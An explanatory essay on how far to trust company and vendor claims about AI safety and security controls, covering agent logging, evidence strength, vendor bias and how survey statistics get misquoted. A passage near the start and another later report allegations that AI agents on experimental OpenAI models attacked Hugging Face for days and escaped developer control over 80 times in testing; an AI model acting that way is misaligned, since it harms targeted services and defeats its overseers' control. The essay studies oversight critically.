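# How reliable are industry claims about adopting AI safety and security controls?

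## What companies claim about AI controls, and what could back it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), use it or sell protection for it all publish statements about the safety and security of AI systems. An adoption claim is a statement that an organisation, or a share of organisations, has a given control in place, meaning a measure to prevent, limit or detect harm from an AI system. For example, a bank may state that it records everything its AI software does, or a security firm may report that some percentage of large companies do the same. Most adoption claims are self-reports, in which an organisation describes itself and nobody else has checked the description. Buyers, journalists and legislators still use these claims when they choose a product or decide whether an industry needs a law, usually because they have nothing better.

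A typical security control is to restrict which employees and programs can open the files that hold a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The weights make up most of the model, so anyone who copies those files can run it without the safeguards its developer built around it.

Testing for dangerous capabilities before release is a safety control. Testers try to find out whether a new model can, for example, give expert help with a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack unsupervised. If the results cross the developer's threshold, the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back. Government bodies do some of this testing too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety issues in unreleased models, and that the developers addressed them before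 release.

The word "control" covers more than these examples. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a control, under *security control*, as a safeguard or countermeasure that protects information and meets a set of security requirements. Under *security control and privacy control*, it can be any "process, policy, device, practice, or other actions which modify risk". A firm that has written a policy and done little else can report a control under that second definition. TechInformed describes an early 2026 survey of 1,042 security and IT professionals, from a report by the security vendor Check Point, in which 45% of organisations had documented AI security policies and 14% actively enforced and audited them. A headline about AI controls based on this survey could give either figure, depending on whether the writer counts a documented policy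 as a control.

### Four claims that look like one

"We have controls on our AI" can mean any of the following:

1. The control exists. Somebody has written the policy, installed the tool or run the test.
2. The control covers the systems that matter. Coverage is the share of an organisation's AI systems to which the control really applies.
3. The control works. Efficacy is how well it does its job once it is in place.
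4. The control meets a stated standard, meaning a named set of requirements that somebody could look up.

Professional assessors already separate most of these claims. In a NIST *security assessment*, the assessor determines how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome" against the system's requirements. This tests existence, efficacy and conformity to a standard. Coverage needs separate attention, because an assessor can confirm all three for one system while the firm runs forty others without the control.

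True statements about safeguards also mislead most easily about coverage, meaning which systems have the safeguards. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed against OpenAI that November, alleges that the company puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them while it trains and experiments. If that is right, a customer could have read an accurate description of ChatGPT's safeguards and learned nothing about the models used in the attack.

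Logging of AI agents is a control that can illustrate all four claims. An agent is a program in which an AI model takes actions itself, such as editing files, sending requests to other software, or changing settings. A log records those actions. Suppose a company states, "We log our AI agents."

The existence of a log is the easiest part to establish, but it proves less than one would hope. Pogorelec (2026), in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions*, summarised a survey by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks in which 53% of engineers logged agent actions under their own identities or personal access tokens. Their employers can still truthfully report that agent actions are logged.

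A firm can't accurately report what share of its agents its logs cover unless it has a full list of those agents, and many firms lack one. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry non-profit, reported in April that 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their environments. *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026), a report by the security vendor Salt Security, found that only 12.5% of respondents could consistently trace the full path of all their agents, from the instruction through the tools used to the outcome. That is a strict test, since a firm that can trace nineteen of its twenty agents fails it along with firms that can trace none. The share of firms that log their agents at all must therefore be larger than 12.5%.

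A log can cover every agent and still not let anyone find out afterwards what happened. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 40% of organisations had been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions, rising to 46% in finance. The 40% may include firms that had no log and firms that failed once in a hundred attempts, so it is not a failure rate for logging. Borrowed identities are one plausible reason for the failures. If an agent acts under a developer's name, the log shows the developer's name, and an investigator struggles to tell which of the two deleted the database. Reconstruction can also be slow. Among Salt's respondents, 15.7% could reconstruct everything an agent did yesterday within minutes, and 64.5% would need hours or days of manual work. Hours may be fine for a quarterly review, but that is too slow for someone who has to decide whether to shut the agent down now.

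Whether the log meets a standard depends on what the standard requires. If a standard required only that a firm record each action and keep the record for six months, logs that record an agent's actions under a borrowed identity would pass. The same logs would fail if each entry also had to identify the agent. The word "compliant" is therefore only as informative as the requirement behind it, and the same is true of security certificates.

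Survey questions can cover whether organisations regularly test a control, and so have reason to think it would work, as well as whether the control exists. ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security, found in its 2026 poll that 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy. Only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system in a security incident.

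### Evidence in order of strength

Financial auditors have long had to rank evidence. Under *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US board that oversees company audits, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from internal company sources alone. Applying that principle to AI controls gives roughly the following order.

The weakest support for a claim is a bare statement, such as a line on a website or an executive's quote. It shows that the company was willing to make the claim in public, and it gives readers something to ask about. Survey answers belong in the same category, because a larger sample only measures respondents' beliefs more precisely. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* that managers in a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at large companies were reporting on their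 own teams, so the figures reflect what those managers believe is running.

A published document is better because it is specific and has a date. Examples from frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) are safety frameworks, which are policies on how a company will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models, and system cards, which report on a particular model's behaviour and risks. Outsiders can later hold the company to what it wrote, or notice when the text changes. But they cannot learn from it what staff do in the rush before a launch. Brundage and colleagues also point out that public information usually lacks the detail needed to establish the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

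An attestation is a signed statement, by the organisation itself or an outside assessor, that the organisation meets stated requirements. The signature makes someone responsible for the claim. An attestation also usually has a defined scope, and it provides no evidence about anything outside that scope. If the company signs for itself, the attestation is still a self-report, though getting it wrong is riskier than with an unsigned claim. If an assessor signs, the strength of the evidence depends on what the assessor examined. For example, checking last month's logs gives better evidence that the company keeps logs than reading its logging policy does.

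An outside test is the first kind of evidence that bears directly on whether a control works. Independent testers try to steal a protected file, get a model to give a forbidden answer, or reconstruct a day of an agent's actions from its log. A failure proves that the control can fail, but a pass shows only that these testers did not beat it with the time and access they had. Limited access is the usual weakness. Brundage and colleagues argue that company statements draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, while outside assessors can be free of conflicts of interest but often cannot see enough to judge the risk. This is the case for an audit, in which an outside party examines non-public evidence to determine whether a claim is true or a standard is met. Even then, the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

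Continuous observation comes last because AI systems keep changing. An accurate finding can become misleading within a month if a developer updates the model or a customer connects a new tool. Brundage and colleagues say some audit conclusions stay valid for only days or weeks. They want "living assessments, not stale PDFs", with automated monitoring of the parts that change quickly, fresh reviews after a major release or incident, and findings that expire once their assumptions no longer hold. But monitoring can't detect what an agent does outside its reach. And if the company runs the monitor and publishes a summary, readers are still relying on a self-report, though a better-informed one.

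The order is a rule of thumb, and it fails when strong evidence isn't relevant to the claim. Auditors assess relevance separately from reliability for this reason. Under the PCAOB standard, relevance depends partly on whether a procedure tests the assertion directly and on when it takes place. An expert attack on one chatbot is excellent evidence about that chatbot, but an honest internal inventory would be better evidence of how widely the company applies its controls.

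### Who is speaking, and which way their interest pulls

A firm that sells security products gains when the adoption of controls looks low. Salt Security, for example, released the survey with the 12.5% figure on 13 October 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026). The 17.5% in that title is the share of respondents whose organisations can automatically interrupt a misbehaving agent in production. Fifteen days after releasing the survey, Salt Security (2026) announced a product called Autonomous Defense. Its survey summary for the first half of the year, *The Era of Agentic Security Is Here* (2026), advises abandoning older web firewalls for a platform with "Agentic Detection and Response", a category Salt sells.

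Like Salt, other vendors have a commercial interest in the results of their surveys. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) covers a Cisco survey of 2,050 IT operations staff and engineers, in which 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined ownership of AI monitoring. Cisco owns the monitoring firm Splunk, and its president commented that common data platforms were the key to trustworthy agents. Security vendors benefit from showing both wide AI use and weak protection, so their interest can bias both figures. Palo Alto Networks, for example, reported that 99% of organisations use agents in software development and that 37% enforce manual security reviews. Vendors can also be involved in surveys that non-profits publish. The Cloud Security Alliance published another agent survey in April 2026, and TechInformed notes that Zenity, which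 sells agent security, commissioned it.

AI developers, and companies that use AI, benefit when their adoption of controls looks high, because customers, regulators and insurers want reassurance. The people who fill in surveys could be biased in either direction. A security chief who wants a bigger budget has a reason to report weak controls, while one who answers to the board for existing controls has a reason to report strong ones. The California Attorney General's complaint is a useful source on OpenAI, but it was written to win a case.

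A source's interest in a claim is a reason to check the claim, but does not refute it. Salt's 12.5% may well be close to the truth. A better reason for caution than Salt's interest is that the figure comes from some 380 responses that, as Radar Digital notes, do not represent all organisations that use agents. Agreement between Salt and Palo Alto Networks adds less than it seems to, because both sell security and gain from the same answer. Knowing a source's interest does help show what to check first. For a vendor's figure, that is how strict the question was and whom the vendor asked. For a developer's assurance, it is which systems the assurance leaves out. Statements against interest deserve extra weight. If OpenAI did tell the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, as the complaint alleges, that is stronger evidence than another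 assurance from the company or another accusation from the state would be.

### Why self-reports still deserve a hearing

Discarding every self-report would leave almost no evidence, because nobody has run an outside test for most companies and most controls. For example, the people who know whether a bank logs its AI agents' activity are the bank's own employees.

Secrecy is sometimes legitimate. A developer that published exactly how its safeguards detect requests about biological weapons would help people evade them, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many such details should stay confidential. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns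 permit, and keep the full text for five years. A redaction is therefore weak evidence of anything, but readers have to take the missing text on trust.

The same law also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not misstate their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue to recover. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so the lawsuit and the publicity probably deter more than the fine. The law does not cover a security vendor that publishes a slanted survey or a retailer that exaggerates its logging.

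Older laws reach further. California sued OpenAI under unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, and alleges that the company misled the public with assurances about monitoring and secure test environments. Florida had already sued in June 2026, claiming that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks* (2026). Florida disputes, among other assurances, a LinkedIn advertisement telling parents that ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections" built in, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. OpenAI may defeat these allegations, but they show that an adoption claim in an advertisement can be challenged in court.

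Legal risk adds more credibility to specific self-reports than to vague ones. A company risks little by publishing "We take security seriously" because the claim is close to impossible to disprove. If "We log every action of every agent and keep the record for a year" were false, a court, a customer or a former employee could demonstrate it, so a company with competent lawyers will usually have checked the claim before putting it in writing.

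## Tracing a statistic to its source

Adoption figures usually reach readers second-hand. A buyer sees one on a vendor's slide, or a legislator's aide finds one in a consultancy's report, and the respectable name on the cover makes it feel unnecessary to look further back. Citation laundering is the process by which a weak or misread figure gains authority as respectable sources repeat it without going back to the origin. Nobody has to lie for this to happen. A typical case runs like this:

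1. Researchers publish a narrow finding, for example that most companies which had one kind of security incident lacked a certain control.
2. A press release puts the percentage in the headline and the condition ("which had one kind of security incident") somewhere after it.
3. A news item shortens the release and drops the condition, so the finding now seems to be about companies in general.
4. A consultancy cites the news item in a report. The footnote works, and the page it leads to contains the sentence, so a reader who checks one link back finds nothing wrong.
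5. Someone asks an AI search tool how many companies have the control. The tool retrieves the report, the news item and a few copies of each, and repeats the short version.

By then the figure appears to have four or five sources, which agree because they all trace back to one survey. It is still self-reported, no matter how many reputable sources repeat it.

Tracing a figure means working back along the chain and then forward again:

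1. Find the first publication, meaning the document by the people who collected the data. A press release from the same organisation is close, but it is already a summary.
2. Read the question that respondents answered. Many reports don't print their questionnaires, in which case the label on the chart is the next best thing.
3. Write down the base, which is the group of which the percentage is a share, and turn it into a number of organisations.
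4. Compare the wording at each link. Look for conditions that vanish, adjectives that vanish, and plans that turn into accomplishments.

People skip the third step, although it is the most useful. "97%" looks equally plausible whether it represents 76 companies or 582, but those are obviously different findings.

### 76 companies or 582

Those two numbers come from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts this annual study, and IBM, which sells security products among other things, publishes it. The 2025 edition was the first to ask about the security of AI. It draws on 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations that had all suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these organisations, 13% said that an incident involving one of their AI models or applications had led to a breach. Of that 13%, 97% said they had lacked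 proper AI access controls, meaning limits on who and what can use the AI system.

Thirteen per cent of 600 is 78 organisations, and 97% of 78 is about 76. The finding is about those 76.

IBM's own publications word the 97% figure inconsistently. One summary page in IBM's report labels it as the share of organisations that "reported an AI-related breach and lacked proper AI access controls". Read literally, that would mean nearly every organisation in the study had done both. The headline of the press release from IBM (2025) uses the correct base, but a bullet below it gives the 97% as companies "not having AI access controls in place", omitting the word "proper". A company that keeps its AI tools behind one shared password has an access control, but not a proper one, so the bullet makes a stronger claim than the report does.

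IBM's company blog post *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) gave the figure as 97% of breached organisations "that experienced an AI-related security incident". At least three pages outside IBM repeated it. The trade publication CPO Magazine reported the findings in August. PYMNTS's *IBM Finds Improper Controls in 97% of AI-Related Data Breaches* credited CPO Magazine and quoted IBM's full sentence, including the condition about AI-related incidents. In November, AIChief's *IBM warns of oversight gap in AI-related data breaches* (2025) cited PYMNTS but left out that condition, stating that "97 percent of breached companies admitted they did not have sufficient protections" governing access to AI systems.

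All 600 organisations in the study had been breached, so omitting "that experienced an AI-related security incident" changed the base from 78 organisations to 600, and the number the finding describes from 76 to 582. AIChief's previous sentence does mention AI-related breaches, and a careful reader could connect the two, but people who borrow a statistic tend to copy only the sentence that contains the number.

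| Link | Wording of the claim | Base | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, full report | Lacked proper AI access controls | Breached through AI | About 76 of 78 |
| IBM, press release bullet | Had no AI access controls | Breached through AI | About 76 of 78, for a stronger claim |
| PYMNTS | Lacked proper AI access controls | Breached through AI | About 76 of 78 |
| AIChief | Lacked sufficient protections | All breached companies | About 582 of 600 |

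The 97% cannot serve as an adoption figure because the 2025 report doesn't give the number of the other 522 that had proper controls. The share of all 600 that lacked them could be anywhere from about 13%, if all 522 had them, to nearly 100%, if none did.

The 97% figure is also weak evidence that missing controls lead to breaches, which is how IBM presents it ("Ungoverned systems are more likely to be breached"). Supporting that claim would require knowing what share of companies whose AI was not breached also lacked proper controls. If that share were also 97%, the finding would show only that hardly any companies have proper controls.

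The 97% figure has two limitations even when the report's sentence is quoted exactly. The report does not print the question behind the figure or define "proper", so respondents may have applied very different standards. The sample of organisations was also hand-picked, and IBM acknowledges that a margin of error cannot be calculated from it.

### What the 2026 figures add

The next edition has most of the missing comparison. The 2026 study covered 602 organisations, again all breached. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that roughly one in five had an AI-related breach, that 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls, and that only 40% of organisations used access controls on AI models and data. Because the 40% figure covers the whole sample, we can use it to estimate how common missing controls were among firms that had no AI-related breach.

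Of the 602 firms, one in five, or about 120, reported an AI breach, and 92% of those, or about 111, lacked access controls. If 40% of all the firms used access controls, about 361 did not. Subtracting the 111 leaves about 250 firms without controls among the 482 that reported no AI breach, or about 52%.

So the contrast is between 92% and roughly 52%. Those numbers would mean that 31% of firms without controls had an AI breach, against 4% of firms with them. Some of that gap is probably hindsight, which makes it weaker evidence for access controls than it looks. A company that has just lost data through an AI tool is likely to conclude that its controls weren't proper, whatever it would have said a week earlier. Firms that barely use AI also complicate the comparison, because they may have neither AI access controls nor any AI to breach.

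The 52% rests on the assumption that the two questions measured the same thing, and there is reason to doubt it. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a careful reading of the full report, notes that "proper" controls include role-based access (permissions that depend on a person's job) and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). It describes the 40% as the share of firms that applied any access controls to AI. A firm with weak controls could therefore count as lacking proper controls on one question and as having controls on the other. If so, fewer than 111 of the AI-breached firms had no controls at all, more of the 361 must come from the other group, and 52% is a minimum.

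The format of the question could push the estimate the other way. If respondents chose access controls from a list, some firms that had them may not have ticked the box, and the 60% without controls would be too high. Emerging Europe makes this point about a different item in the study, the 19% of organisations that reported coordinating their governance and security teams. The article also gives the share with an AI breach as 21%, but this rounding difference only lowers the estimate from 52% to 51% and matters far less than the mismatch between the questions.

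The 40% is much more useful than the 92% for judging how widely companies protect their AI, though it describes only companies that had been breached. The 92% gets more attention. Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026) calls it the number that matters and advises regulated organisations to treat it as a "sector-wide benchmark". Kiteworks sells software that controls what data AI systems can reach. The 92% comes from about 120 firms across 17 industries, all included because their AI had already been breached.

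IBM says it recruits a different set of organisations with similar characteristics for each annual study. The 97% and 92% figures therefore describe different firms, and the change between them does not show that companies improved.

### Checking every base

A report like IBM's contains dozens of percentages with several different bases, so a writer can get one right and the next one wrong. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), by the law firm Baker Donelson, correctly gives the 92% as a share of organisations with an AI-related incident. The same sentence then says that 68% lacked AI governance policies, as though that were a share of the same group. According to Emerging Europe, the 68% is a share of all the breached organisations. It also combines the 35% that had no policy with the 33% that were still writing one.

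A case that is harder to spot is *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), an article in Security Management, a magazine for security professionals. It reports that 38% of organisations required IT approval before deploying AI, down from 45% in 2025. But the 45% in IBM's 2025 report was a share of organisations with an AI governance policy. Only 37% had one, so the 45% amounts to about 17% of the whole sample. If the 2026 question kept the same base, the 38% is a share of the 32% with a policy, or about 12% of all the breached companies surveyed. A reader of the article would think that more than a third of them had an approval process.

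The same article dropped a condition from the year's headline cost. IBM (2026) announced that the average cost was $6 million for malicious breaches in which attackers used AI, and $4.99 million for all breaches. Security Management gave $6 million as the global average for a data breach, "up from" $4.99 million a year earlier. The $4.99 million was the new average, and the previous year's was $4.44 million. The magazine had IBM's material and published on the day the study came out, so a figure can be misreported without being copied many times.

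IBM's own comparisons also need checking against their source. IBM says that attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches in 2026, a 56% increase, which matches a rise to 25% from the 16% in its 2025 report. However, IBM described that 16% as a share of all data breaches, of which only 51% were malicious. If malicious breaches were again about half of the total in 2026, a quarter of them would be about 13% of all breaches, a fall from 16%. IBM may have used the same base both times and worded the 2025 figure loosely, but only the questionnaires could settle that.

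Sometimes a statistic is accurate, but coverage omits the group it describes. IBM reports that 85% of organisations planned to spend more on security after learning what the most advanced AI models could do in cyberattacks, compared with 64% in the original study. For the follow-up, Ponemon went back to the 602 organisations and got answers from 456, of which 356 were aware of the new models. The 85% is a share of those 356, or about 303 organisations, which is half of the original sample. The press release discloses this in its closing paragraph, but Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that 85% of breached organisations planned to spend more. The figure also measures planned spending rather than adoption of controls.

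Some news coverage repeats the figures carefully. Cybersecurity Dive kept the 92% and the 40% apart, each with its own base. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*, an article for the news site The Decoder, also kept the condition on the 92%. Yet Joos wrote that a compromised connection, application or cloud service was the way in at about one in five affected companies. IBM's release gives 27% for compromised connections, applications and plug-ins, and another 27% for cloud misconfigurations. "One in five" was the share of firms that had an AI breach at all, and Joos seems to have put it in the wrong sentence. Because an article can get one figure right and another wrong, a reader has to check the base of each figure in the report itself.

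### When the source itself fails

Tracing a statistic can also lead to a source that doesn't support it. A withdrawn paper on cyberattacks and several reports with faulty footnotes are examples. These examples aren't evidence of how many companies have controls on their AI.

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) attributed 80.83% of recorded ransomware events to "threat actors utilizing AI". Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The paper came from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security vendor Safe Security. Such a precise figure suggests that somebody had examined some 2,800 attacks and found AI in four out of five.

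The paper's figures come from classifying gangs rather than individual attacks. It labels eight ransomware gangs as AI-enabled and counts all 2,272 of their attacks towards the total, including 815 by LockBit. This method doesn't require evidence that any particular attack used AI. If a gang had once used a chatbot to polish an email, all its attacks that year could count as AI-enabled.

The evidence for the labels is also thin. The footnote for Akira, a gang with 314 attacks in the count, leads to a page whose title describes Akira as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". Siegel and colleagues use this prediction about the following year to classify attacks that had already happened.

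The 80.83% is 2,272 out of 2,811 events, and that total covers only ten gangs, though a reader would take it to mean ransomware attacks in general. A quick check would have shown this, because a later table in the paper lists the ten gangs' yearly attacks and its 2024 column adds up to exactly 2,811. Eight of the gangs are the ones labelled AI-enabled. The other two, Play with 340 attacks and Medusa with 199, account for all the attacks counted as not AI-enabled. Yet the table's heading calls all ten gangs "AI Associated", and on that description the share would have been 100%.

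The claim grew as it was repeated. The paper's executive summary already said that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, although its data concerned gangs rather than attacks. *Newsletter #59* (2025) from Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, the research group behind the paper, said that 80% of ransomware attacks "are now powered by AI". In September, Sivesind's *When Ransomware Meets AI* (2025), written for the security news site SecureWorld, repeated that version and said the statistic came from "comprehensive, real-world data". TechRadar's headline, *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, went further by presenting the remaining attacks, those by Play and Medusa, as a separate finding.

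Security researchers who follow these gangs later criticized the paper. Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous" and objected that it described almost every major ransomware group as using AI but gave no evidence, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He also pointed out that it treated Emotet, malware that had been gone for years, as AI-driven. Marcus Hutchins said he had laughed at the title and then harder at the methodology. MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews".

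Critics also raised a possible conflict of interest. Techzine reported that two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which was funding the collaboration. The title page lists two Safe Security employees among the four authors, but it doesn't mention the board seats. The arithmetic is a better reason to reject the percentage, but a reader who took the MIT name as a sign of independence would have wanted to know about the professors' ties to the company.

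Michael Siegel, one of the MIT authors, promised an updated version. He told reporters that the paper's main points were that ransomware attackers were increasingly using AI, that somebody should find a way to measure this, and that companies could prepare. These points are much more modest than the title, which ended with "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven", and the second implies that the paper had not measured AI's role.

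Withdrawing a source does little to correct the articles that repeat its claims. MIT Sloan removed references to the working paper from its own article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, according to an editor's note. Other outlets have to make their own corrections, and a search can still turn up the old claim. AI search tools can either repeat or reject it. TechRadar found that Google's AI search assistant correctly rejected the 80% figure as "not supported by current data", but this was after prominent researchers had attacked the paper in public. A tool that summarises online sources has much less evidence for rejecting a bad statistic when no one has criticised it, which is the usual situation for figures about access controls.

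In the reports with faulty footnotes, tracing fails at the first step because the footnote doesn't lead to the right source. GPTZero checked 45 citations in a report by the consultancy KPMG and found 5 accurate. GPTZero sells a citation checker, so it benefits from finding errors in a famous firm's report, but the Financial Times verified its KPMG findings. The accounting firm EY Canada and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, have also published reports with erroneous citations.

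A claim with a bad footnote may still be true, but the reader can't use the footnote to check it. Until someone finds a real source, the claim is an unsupported statement by the firm that published it. A large number of footnotes also makes a report look more authoritative, since few people who see 45 of them will open any.

Checking a few citations at random is a good way to spot a very bad report, but it can easily miss occasional errors. With 5 accurate citations out of 45, a reader who checked two at random would find at least one faulty citation 99% of the time. If one footnote in twenty were wrong, ten random checks would still miss every error about 60% of the time. A reader relying on a single figure should therefore start with the footnote for that figure.

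## Judging how a survey got its number

Surveys that seem comparable often measure different things, so a correctly quoted figure can still mislead. Recent estimates of the share of organisations that protect their AI range from 13% to 64%, and readers see all of them described as "adoption of AI security".

The highest figure, 64%, comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) and is the share of respondents with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 24% of businesses using, adopting or considering AI had practices to manage its cyber risks. SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks survey reveals organizations are failing to implement strong technical controls* (2025) reports that 17% of organisations had technical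 controls that block public AI tools. THE Journal's *AI Security Controls Lag Behind Adoption of AI Cloud Services* covers a 2025 survey by the cloud security vendor Wiz, in which fewer than one in seven organisations had AI-specific controls.

| Survey and figure | Sample | Recruitment | Question or measure | Base | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, 64% | 804 executives, officials, academics and others in 92 countries | Not explained; 14 outside bodies contributed to the survey | Whether the organisation has a process to assess the security of AI tools before deployment | All respondents | The Forum, with the consultancy Accenture, which sells security services |
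| DSIT, 24% | 2,112 UK businesses, of which about a third qualified for the question | Random draw from a business database, then mostly phone calls | Whether the organisation has "specific cyber security practices or processes" for AI risks | Businesses using, adopting or actively considering AI | DSIT and the Home Office |
| Kiteworks, 17% | 461 security, IT, risk and compliance professionals | Not reported; the research firm Centiment ran the survey | Exact question not reported; blocking of public AI tools combined with scanning for sensitive data | Apparently all respondents | Kiteworks, which sells data controls |
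| Wiz, 13% | 100 cloud professionals from 96 organisations | Not reported; charts credit Wiz and Gatepoint | Strategies for managing AI risk, one of which was a type of security tool | Apparently all respondents | Wiz, which sells that type of tool |

All four figures could be accurate at once.

### Which companies count

The UK survey has by far the best-documented design. Ipsos, the research firm that runs it, drew businesses at random from a commercial database covering every sector and used 29,240 of the records. Interviewers called each business at least seven times unless they got an interview, got a refusal, or learned enough to judge whether it was eligible. In total, 2,112 businesses took part, 96% of them by phone. The survey leaves out sole traders, businesses with no IT or online presence, and most of the public sector.

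A proportional sample would have contained hardly any large companies, because 81% of UK businesses with employees have fewer than ten. Ipsos therefore sampled larger firms more heavily, then weighted the answers by size, sector and region to match each group's share of the business population.

Weighting matters a great deal when big and small firms behave differently. DSIT's main report gives the 24% only as a total, although the accompanying data tables break most questions down by size. A more ordinary control, a formal policy on cyber security risks, shows the effect:

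| Employees | Have a formal policy | Share of interviews | Share of UK businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 31% | 55% | 81% |
| 10–49 | 52% | 24% | 16% |
| 50–249 | 75% | 14% | 3% |
| 250 or more | 89% | 7% | 1% |

Weighting each row by its share of UK businesses gives 36%, which is DSIT's published total. Simply counting the answers, which weights each row by its share of interviews, gives 46%. With the same answers within each size band, a survey that interviewed equal numbers from each band would produce 62%, and one that interviewed only large companies would produce 89%.

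The right weighting depends on what the figure is used for. An estimate of how many businesses need help should count a nine-person garage and a bank equally. An estimate of how much of the country's AI use is protected should give the bank far more weight, and no survey in the table does that.

Company size probably explains much of the gap between 64% and 24%. DSIT counts a business as large once it has 250 employees, while the Forum counts any employer with up to 1,000 as small. More than a third of the Forum's respondents were chief information security officers, a job that very small businesses, such as garages, don't usually have.

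### Who answers for the company

The person who answers a survey for an organisation may not know the answers. Ipsos interviewers asked for the senior person with most responsibility for cyber security. In businesses with fewer than ten employees, this was most often a chief executive, an owner or another senior manager, and only 3% of respondents had an IT role. In large businesses, 39% of respondents were IT directors or other IT staff. Even so, 22% of businesses could not say whether they had cyber insurance and 18% did not know whether they held any of three common security certificates, and both questions are easier than one about AI practices.

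The World Economic Forum's 804 respondents included 316 chief information security officers, 105 chief executives and 123 other top executives. The other 260, about a third, held other positions, and the Forum's methodology mentions academics, civil society and public-sector security leaders. Its press release, *New Report*, describes all 804 as "global business leaders", but a professor's answer about a university's software checks isn't evidence about business.

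Surveys also differ in how they treat people who say they don't know. In the Forum's survey, 29% answered no and 7% didn't know, but the chart comparing 2026 with 2025 combines them as 36% "No". Leaving out the don't-knows would raise the share answering yes from 64% to 69%. Only outside checks can settle whether the people who gave an answer did so truthfully.

### What counts as a control

The Forum's survey required little for a yes. It counted the 24% of respondents who reviewed each tool once as yes, along with the 40% who reviewed their tools periodically. Neither answer required a written process, a competent reviewer or the power to reject a tool.

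The word "specific" makes DSIT's question narrower. Suppose a company has its security team review every new program, AI or not. It could truthfully tell the Forum that it assesses AI tools before deployment and tell Ipsos that it has no specific practices for AI.

The DSIT question also offered two kinds of no, one of which was that the business "may implement these in the next 12 months". DSIT's report describes the 38% of businesses that chose this answer as planning to implement such practices, but "may" is much weaker than "planning". A writer who added them to the businesses that already have AI security practices could claim that 62% have such practices or will soon, though more than half of that group said only that they may implement them.

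In Kiteworks' survey, 17% of respondents both blocked access to public AI tools and scanned for sensitive data that staff might send to them. Another 40% restricted AI use through training and audits, 20% relied on warnings without monitoring, and 13% had no specific policy. Each respondent seems to have picked one option from a single question. If so, 57% had either the technical measures or training and audits. Kiteworks, which sells technical controls, could have led with that number but led with 17%.

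Wiz chose an even more convenient definition of a control. The "fewer than one in seven" seems to be the 13% who used AI security posture management, software sold by Wiz that finds AI systems in a company's cloud and checks how they are configured. Yet 35% of the same respondents ran audits to find shadow AI (AI tools that staff use without approval). Such an audit is an AI-specific control in the ordinary sense, so the survey's own answers contradict the headline unless "control" means a product.

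Differing definitions also cause problems when a publisher compares its survey with someone else's. In the Kiteworks survey, 40% said they had fully implemented an AI governance framework. Kiteworks compared this with a finding by the research firm Gartner that 12% of organisations had dedicated AI governance structures, and called the difference a gap between perception and reality. Some respondents may be overconfident, but the 28-point difference doesn't measure that, because different people answered the two surveys and an organisation can have a written framework without a dedicated committee.

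### Firms that are only considering AI

DSIT's 24% is a share of the 31% of businesses that had adopted AI tools (21%), were adopting them (4%) or were actively considering them (6%). Businesses still considering AI have little reason to have security practices for it yet, so including them probably lowers the result.

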